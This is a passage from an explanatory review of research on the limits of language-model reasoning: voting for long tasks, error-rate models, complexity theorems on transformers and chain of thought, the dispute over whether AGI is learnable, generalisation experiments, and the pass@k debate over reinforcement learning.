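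A task with 99 times as many steps needs a lead of only one more vote for the same chance of success, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The total number of requests therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three votes because GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand moves in its shorter replies.

Voting would be much less efficient if each reply covered more moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would get only 8% of its replies entirely right if each reply contained 255 moves, so the program would need many more replies to find correct ones that match.

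Voting also depends on the model not repeating the same mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both. The program also discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 votes. In some replies, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and so chose an illegal move.

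This experiment shows that a small model can do every step of a task that much stronger models failed, so accumulated errors set no fixed limit on task length. But people and ordinary software did the planning. The researchers supplied the procedure and decided how to divide the task, and their program passed on the positions and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution and not the insight needed to find a strategy, although they note that LLMs usually suggest this same procedure when asked.

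The result is strong evidence against LeCun's claim that an autoregressive model's errors must eventually ruin a long answer, at least when a program can check for agreement along the way. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because few jobs can be done by following a procedure simple enough for a few lines of code. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also decided how to split each problem into parts. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

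### Steps that fail every time

Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. In *LEAD*, a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping. They supplied the strategy and asked for one move per request, as Meyerson and colleagues had done. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of 8% or less on every move. On Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few.

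The models mostly chose the right move on these hard steps but copied the board incorrectly. In a long row of checkers of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The hard steps differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest positions in the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, starts with the same single-move requests. If the replies disagree, the program asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote on the move in question. This helps because a model can get a step right when it arrives there from an easier position. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. GPT-5.2's success rates on whole puzzles were:

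| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single moves with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 failed every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but solved nearly all of those with 16, because success depended on whether a puzzle contained a step that was hard for GPT-5.2. This contradicts the p^n model, under which a longer puzzle is always harder. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour from zero to 76%, but used about 7 million tokens for 195 moves.

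### What a constant error rate fails to predict

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers. Across about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, a constant, independent error rate fit the results poorly. They propose that the errors come from small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. These inaccuracies build up as the task gets longer, until a wrong token replaces the right one.

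Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Here is how that curve compares with p^n when both give 50% at 69 steps:

| Steps | p^n | Raju and Netrapalli's curve (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 127 | 28% | 19% |
| 255 | 8% | 5% |
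| 1,023 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Accuracy stays nearly perfect for longer and then falls faster, which looks even more like a collapse. The good fit doesn't prove attention is the cause, since a curve with two adjustable numbers will usually fit better than one with a single adjustable number. But another experiment supports the idea. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The miscounted checkers also suggest models have trouble keeping track of many similar symbols.

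Raju and Netrapalli tested models on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that always had 10 disks, and varied only the number of moves they asked for. They supplied a procedure and shuffled the disk labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves rose, so asking for a longer list of moves is enough to cause a collapse even when the puzzle stays the same.

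But length can't fully explain Apple's results. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, the typical first error would come between moves 60 and 70 with 8, 10 or 12 disks. In Apple's study, the first error came later with 10 disks than with 8, and sometimes early again with 12, perhaps because the model changed its method as the puzzle grew. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed methods on ordinary addition, where its accuracy was erratic and their formula failed completely. The formula worked again when they made the model follow a fixed procedure.

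Errors in long tasks can also come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context was. An average error rate per step would predict them poorly, because most runs go well and a few fail completely.

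## What mathematical results say about the limits of these models

Experiments show only where particular models failed, but a theorem can cover every model of a given design, including ones nobody has trained yet, if its assumptions hold. Several theorems prove limits on what an LLM can work out before it writes anything, though these limits are much weaker once it writes a chain of thought. The most ambitious result, a claimed proof that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data, has a serious gap.

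### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token collect information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. A layer processes all the input tokens at the same time, which makes training efficient on chips that do many calculations in parallel. The number of layers is the same for a short question and a long one.

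Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a long list of instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. In a single pass through the network, each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, so a network with 80 layers cannot follow 1,000 swaps this way.

The network can take a shortcut by combining each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, which it can work out without knowing where the ball is. This would reduce 1,000 swaps to 500 rearrangements, then 250, and so on, until one remained after ten rounds. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer network could fit 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so with this method no fixed number of layers is enough for every list. For up to four cups, a cleverer method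 needs only a fixed number of rounds, but most theorists believe that no such method exists for five.

### The class TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this limit. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which is defined by circuits. A circuit is a set of simple units, called gates, connected without loops. In TC⁰, each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that requires at least four switches on for the inputs 110011. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits can solve it at every input length with the same depth, meaning the same number of rounds of parallel counting, and if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length, such as n² or n³.

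TC⁰ is small, but it includes the multiplication of long numbers, so the theorem can't explain why a model gets twenty-digit multiplication wrong. If the theorists are right, the problems outside TC⁰ include tracking the ball under five cups, deciding whether a route exists in a network of one-way links (the kind of problem that DeepRD was built on), and checking whether a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction.

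The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the network have a precision of about log n bits for an input of n tokens. This is realistic, since log₂ n is about 20 for a million tokens and real models use 16 or 32 bits. Infinite precision, which would let one number store the entire input, was assumed in earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit still holds at precision far beyond what is practical, so a developer could not avoid it by using more bits.

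Two other conditions matter more. Most theorists believe that the harder problems lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the input is short. They suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call a potential weakness of scaling. This weakness is mild for the cups, because each extra round of layers doubles the number of swaps the network could handle, but theorists know of no comparable shortcut for the if-then rules.

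### What a chain of thought adds

The 2022 theorem does not apply to a model that reads its own output. In the cup problem, a model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each new token then depends only on the last position and the next swap, which a few layers can handle. Tracking 1,000 swaps takes about 1,000 tokens. The network has the same depth as before, but it runs once for every token and can start each run from the last result.

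In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock) that they probably can't solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much chains of different lengths add:

| Length of chain for n input tokens | If n = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
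|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more; no known problem benefits |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Any task with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Proportional to n² | About 1,000,000 | Deciding whether a route exists through one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |

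P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The results follow from a pair of limits:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with a chain of t tokens. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) means that a chain of thought can imitate a computer step for step. CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t²), which leaves out logarithmic factors, means that a chain of t tokens can't replace much more than t² steps of ordinary computation.

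Merrill and Sabharwal proved the left half by constructing a transformer in which each token records one step of the machine. To read a memory cell, the transformer must find the last token that changed it, and they designed an attention mechanism that does this exactly. The construction needs slightly non-standard components, such as attention that splits equally between the best matches and ignores all other positions, but the right half holds with or without them.

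Li and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They proved that transformers can simulate any circuit with T gates by using a chain of T tokens. The numbers in their network can have a fixed precision, but the list of numbers for each token has to grow with the logarithm of the input length so that every position gets a different label. Their theorem therefore describes a series of slightly larger networks for longer inputs, rather than one network that works at every length. Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit, as the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

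*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested the theory on problems like the cups, which require a model to combine a long series of operations. Small transformers trained with a chain of thought reached perfect accuracy at every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Transformers without a chain failed once the input became too long for their number of layers. Existing reasoning models with public weights also dropped to the baseline without their chain, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew. On these problems, the chain therefore allows computation that the layers can't do alone. The theory only requires that a later pass through the model can use the chain, so the chain need not be a readable or accurate account of that computation.

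A model can also gain depth without writing anything if it runs its layers repeatedly on the same input. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped transformers can do everything that a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and with a logarithmic number of rounds they can do more. The cups example shows why. For 1,000 swaps, combining the swaps in pairs takes ten rounds, while following the ball takes 1,000. The TC⁰ limit therefore applies to a fixed stack of layers that runs once, and developers have at least two ways to avoid it.

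### How long the chain has to be

The right half of Merrill and Sabharwal's formula also sets a minimum length for the chain of thought. If a problem with an input of length n takes a Turing machine at least n³ steps, the chain must have at least roughly n^1.5 tokens. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is about 32,000 tokens, and the real requirement could be far higher.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for a range of problems without relying on unproven conjectures. It also shows that these minimums can't be raised by more than logarithmic factors. To get these results, it uses a less realistic model, in which each attention unit reads a single position instead of combining information from many.

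One problem that motivates the paper is parity, which asks whether a list contains an odd number of ones. It is the same as following a ball under two cups, where each one means "swap" and each zero means "do nothing". Changing any single instruction changes the answer, so if each token in the chain can use only a limited number of instructions, the chain has to grow in proportion to the list. A transformer that blends information could in principle count all the swaps in one pass, since parity is in TC⁰. In practice, transformers have trouble learning parity on long inputs, so the model that limits each token, though less realistic, may be the better guide to how long a chain trained models need.

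Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) found a limit on what a single layer can compute, which depends on the layer's size. Suppose a text lists everyone's mother and everyone's employer, and the question is who employs Anna's mother. Answering it requires composing two functions, which means using the result of one lookup as the input to another. One layer can find Anna's mother, but it has to read the employers at the same time, so it can't use her name to select the right entry. The information it takes from that list must therefore cover every possible name. If each of 10,000 people can have any of 10,000 employers, the list contains about 133,000 bits. A layer that can pass on much less than that will get some questions wrong. A second layer can use the name that the first one found, so a single composition is a weak test of a model with dozens of layers. But the limit on depth applies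 again to a long series of lookups.

### Tasks that need more computation than one pass

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument on the amount of computation rather than its depth. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, one pass through the model takes roughly N² × d operations, whatever the question. A version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters used the same 109 billion operations for every 17-token prompt. Sikka and Sikka conclude that an LLM can't correctly carry out any task that needs more operations than one pass supplies. They cite a 1965 theorem that more computing time always makes some additional problems solvable, so such tasks must exist.

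Their examples include listing every possible string of a given length, multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), and checking by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which would mean comparing it with about 10^17 others. They extend the conclusion to AI agents, including agents that check other agents' work.

The main objection is that one pass produces only one token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 passes, so a task that requires listing many strings gives it extra passes automatically. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a long enough chain of thought lets a model solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ steps.

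Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models briefly and give two reasons for doubting that the extra tokens help. The first is that each pass is still limited, and a single step of the task might exceed the limit. This is not a real obstacle, because an algorithm can be broken into steps as small as those of a Turing machine. The second is that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks, which is true. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the textbook method takes a million multiplications, and Apple's team allowed only 64,000 tokens. But a model that can run code does not need to write out each multiplication, and Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single LLM. Their theorem nevertheless includes agents, which usually take many passes and have tools.

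The matrix example doesn't work even for one pass. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, which take up at least 20,000 tokens. N² alone is then at least 400 million, well over the million multiplications required. Matrix multiplication is also easy to do in parallel, because no entry in the result depends on another. A large model can do many operations in each pass but only a few in sequence, so the results about depth are more informative. Brute-force checking in the 20-city example is slow on any computer, so it is weak evidence about LLMs in particular.

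### The claim that learning AGI is intractable

The results so far concern what a transformer can compute with the best possible parameters. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make the much stronger claim that creating human-level cognition by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Intractable means that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that even moderately large cases cannot be solved in practice.

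They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, present or future. She has perfect data, consisting of situations and the ways people behave in them. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that meets a very low standard:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation described in up to n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that are human-like in that situation. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 25% of the time. The program has to beat random choice by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program some of the time.

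The proof links her task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

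Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours. It would run the method several times, test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best one. If that program did better than chance, the solver would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This procedure would be fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

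van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that merely looks human-like, and that more progress of the current kind won't change this. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to build and join the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the step where the solver hands over its samples. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data a fast program could generate, so the appendix of the original paper specifies a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no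 contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known this for decades, and cryptography depends on patterns that fast methods cannot learn.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so it would also imply that learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, is intractable. It would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. These tasks are learnable because their data have a structure that a suitable method can exploit. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, people's moves in a recorded chess game have to follow the rules of chess.

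van Rooij and colleagues seem to have published no direct answer, but their paper contains material for one. They stress that human thought is general, and that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour might then include patterns as hard as those in the proof. Guerzhoy anticipates this. People have little working memory, so they write down intermediate results when they follow a complicated procedure, and learning becomes easier if the data include those results. If the data leave them out, some behaviour may indeed be unlearnable, such as the output of a person encrypting messages with a secret key. But failing to predict that would hardly show that a system lacks general intelligence.

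The theorem's low standard also makes van Rooij and colleagues' interpretation harder to defend. Writing is a human behaviour, and LLMs predict what people write next far better than chance. The loss of about 2.02 given in the first section for Chinchilla's size and data is equivalent to choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens (e^2.02 ≈ 7.5), from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The theorem therefore can't be describing human text in general, although this doesn't make Chinchilla human-like, and van Rooij and colleagues could answer that much harder situations exist.

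A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language, then either its appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident or a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. This is a good reply to the claim that creating such ability is intractable by any method. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem concerns learning from records of behaviour, because evolution did not produce language that way and had billions of years.

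Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is learnable. A valid proof in either direction would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for each method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others.

### From possible networks to trained ones

Guerzhoy sorted well-known skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply and found that a surprising number concern what a network can learn. One example is LeCun's argument that human-level language requires a model of the world. A large enough network can represent such a model, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text alone.

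Theorems about what a network can learn are harder to prove than theorems about what it can represent, because the proof has to track how the parameters change during training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) shows that training can lead a transformer to a step-by-step method that also works on longer problems than it has seen. The proof tracks the attention weights of an idealised network on a task where each step applies an operation to the current state, the way a swap changes the order of the cups. LLMs learn from a mixture of text that often leaves out the right steps, so the result shows that training can succeed in a favourable case, but not that ordinary training will.

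The theorems therefore do little to explain the failures described in earlier sections. A suitable transformer could solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi within the limits Apple's team set, and the links that R1 missed in DeepRD are unrelated to TC⁰. These models had room for the necessary steps but had not learned to carry them out reliably. Experiments are needed to find out what models do learn from training.

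Trained models also face practical limits that the theorems leave out. The proofs assume a transformer that never makes a mistake, but a trained model's small errors add up over a long chain. The chain also has to fit in the model's context, the text it can process at once. With a context of a million tokens, a model could follow several hundred thousand swaps. If the chain grows with the square of the input length, an input of only 1,000 tokens would be enough to fill that context, and at that point it makes more sense for the model to write a program.

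## What training experiments show about generalisation

Researchers who know what a model was trained on can test whether it learned a general procedure or only learned to reuse patterns in its examples, which Apple's team could not do. A model that has learned long multiplication should be able to multiply numbers longer than any in its training, and one that has learned two operations separately should be able to apply one after the other. This is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and networks trained on a single task often fail at it. For large reasoning models, the main dispute is whether reinforcement learning gives them new skills or makes them more reliable with the skills they have.

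### Multiplication by matching

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues studied long multiplication and two other tasks that combine many simple steps. They drew each calculation as a computation graph, in which each value is a node with arrows to the values calculated from it. For 7 × 49, the starting nodes are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a written 3 and a carried 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. With longer numbers, the graph has more steps in a row and more values to keep track of at once.

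GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. To test whether more practice would help, researchers trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, which included most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained to write out every step of the method. Small networks sometimes start to generalise suddenly after very long training, so the researchers also spent $50,000 training GPT-3 far beyond the point where its accuracy levelled off, but it still did not generalise.

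Dziri and colleagues took each intermediate value in a test problem, together with all the steps leading to it, and counted how often the same calculation occurred in the training data. Calculations from problems the model solved occurred there much more often than calculations from problems it got wrong. The team concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen in training. This is a correlation, and the common pieces may also be the easier ones, but other results support the conclusion. When the models were tested on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size left out of their training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps. The models also learned shortcuts that the team had predicted. For example, 347 × 86 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, so a model can get the last digit right without doing the rest of the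 multiplication.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Before the Apple puzzle study, several of its researchers tested whether models could solve familiar school problems after small changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, into templates with adjustable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and gave them to 25 models. They also made versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on bills over $10, and versions with an irrelevant detail. In one version with an irrelevant detail, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total.

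| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most of the models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, which could mean that they had seen the original questions in training. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that several of the differences were not statistically significant. Phi-3-mini's original score comes from only 100 questions. If each question is an independent trial with an 85% chance of success, the score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a difference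 of 4.3 points could easily be due to chance. The drop across most models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 questions, and every model would have done better on those questions if they happened to have easy numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that questions should not be treated as random trials. They argued that a solver that understands a question should answer every renamed version of it correctly, so any variation in correctness counts against the models. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions. Their standard is reasonable for ideal reasoning, but people also make careless mistakes, and the study did not measure how many such mistakes people make.

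The statistical objection does not apply to the much larger drops caused by irrelevant details. For models such as Llama 3, the problem remained even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the detail. The models may have learned from school problems that every number in a question matters, since in those problems it nearly always does. This is still a failure to generalise, but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

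The two OpenAI models in the table also suggest the weakness is not permanent. Irrelevant details lowered the score of the reasoning model o1-preview by 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o, and extra conditions did not lower o1-preview's score. Claude Opus 4 handled most of the distracting details in the later tests by Gema and colleagues, although those questions were different and simpler.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. It got slightly better at new questions of that kind and worse at questions with two extra conditions. They took this as a sign that more training data will not improve reasoning, but a result from one small model trained on variations of 50 templates can't support such a broad conclusion.

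### Learning to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on graphs alone, so they knew what the training data contained. The task was similar to the one in DeepRD, which took its measure of lookahead from this paper, but the model had to name only the next node on the path to the goal.

The choice of training examples had a large effect. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on these did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. The team then built a training set in which every lookahead distance was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A six-layer network trained on this set found the correct next node almost every time, including in kinds of graphs it had not trained on.

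Saparov and colleagues examined the network's internal calculations to see what it had learned. For every node, the network stored the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If node 3 can be reached from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer records that node 5 can be reached from node 1. The number of steps covered can double with each layer, as it does when swaps are combined in pairs in the cup problem. This is direct evidence that training can produce a real search procedure, because the team found the procedure inside the network rather than inferring it from correct answers.

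However, the procedure did not extend far beyond the training examples. When trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Larger graphs were also much harder to learn. For each graph size, the team trained networks of the same fixed size 14 times, with different random starting values. The share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. For graphs of 31 nodes, the team tried networks of widely varying sizes and found no clear relation between a network's size and how much training it needed.

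Letting the network write out its search one node at a time made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult. Larger networks learned this version from fewer examples, but each example took more computing power, so the total needed was no lower. The team concluded that increasing the size of transformers will not by itself lead to robust search. They added that much larger models might still learn it, or that training on easier graphs first might help.

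### A chain of thought outside its training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested chains of thought in an even simpler world. The data were short strings of letters, transformed by two main operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The networks learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

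The networks were right every time on new strings that used familiar combinations of operations, but they almost always failed on a new combination, even if they had practised both operations in it. In one experiment, the training covered every combination of two operations except using the second one twice. On that missing combination, the networks always wrote correct reasoning but gave the right final answer only 0.01% of the time.

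In another experiment, the networks were trained only on the letter change followed by the move, then tested on the reverse order. They always gave the right answer, but their intermediate steps were wrong. The order of these two operations does not affect the result, so a network that still used the order from its training would get the right answer anyway.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length and format of the problems. Networks trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters so that the result had four. Networks trained on problems with one number of operations failed on problems with a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question lowered accuracy, especially when the change affected the string or the names of the operations.

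The team concludes that a chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. They support this with a theorem that limits the error on new data:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more examples

B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how different the test data are from the training data, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The inequality only sets an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that the error must rise. When Δ is at least 0.5, that limit is B or more, which doesn't restrict the error. Δ is 1 for a completely new combination of operations, so the theorem is compatible with both perfect performance and total failure. The evidence for the mirage therefore has to come from the experiments.

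The experiments also have a weakness. With only two operations and at most three combinations in training, a network can get every training example right by learning each combination as a separate task. Nothing in the training rewards it for treating the operations as parts it can rearrange. Language models train on text with an enormous number of combinations, which makes learning each one separately much less practical. Zhao and colleagues also found that a network learned the new combination quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data. They interpret this as learning one more pattern, but it may also mean that the network had already learned most of what the new combination required.

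### Whether small models can stand for large ones

Both studies used small networks trained on one task, which may behave differently from LLMs. Saparov and colleagues' main search network represented each token with only 16 numbers in its internal layers, whereas LLMs use thousands. It also was not trained on any mathematics, program code or descriptions of search methods, which might have made the task easier to learn.

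Zhao and colleagues answer part of this objection. They trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found similar failures at every size. They then trained two existing models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), further on the letter task, and accuracy again fell as the test data differed more from the training data. But this second test mostly shows the effect of narrow training on a few combinations, and is weaker evidence about what the models had learned from their original, much broader training. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and the team did not use reinforcement learning.

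Large models have done better on these tasks. R1, for example, could search much further ahead in DeepRD before it failed. Small experiments are therefore weak evidence about where a large model's limit lies, though they are good evidence that a model can be highly accurate on familiar cases and still fail completely to generalise.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might succeed where imitating examples did not, because the model can try solutions that nobody has shown it. AlphaGo's successors found new strategies for Go this way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens in language models by comparing each model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning. The comparison used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved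 if any of k attempts is correct, with k as high as 1,024. If training had taught a model to solve new kinds of problems, it should stay ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both are given.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of its attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
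|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On 821 competition-level problems that they had kept out of training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored as follows:

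| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The drop in pass@256 amounts to about 43 problems. On the 2024 AIME, a similar model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once after training, while the base model had solved the same 19 and four more. The team concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already reach, but narrows the range of solutions it can find.

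The narrowing is less consistent than the headline result suggests. When the team compared six training methods, all six gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, by up to 1.2 points, and three matched or beat it on the 821 harder problems. Continued training with one method produced the clear decline.

Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions did better than its base model at every k. A small model can therefore learn new methods of reasoning from examples. The result does not show where the strongest model gets them, since it has no stronger model to learn from.

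### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They reported that the trained model stayed ahead by this measure in competition mathematics, even at high k.

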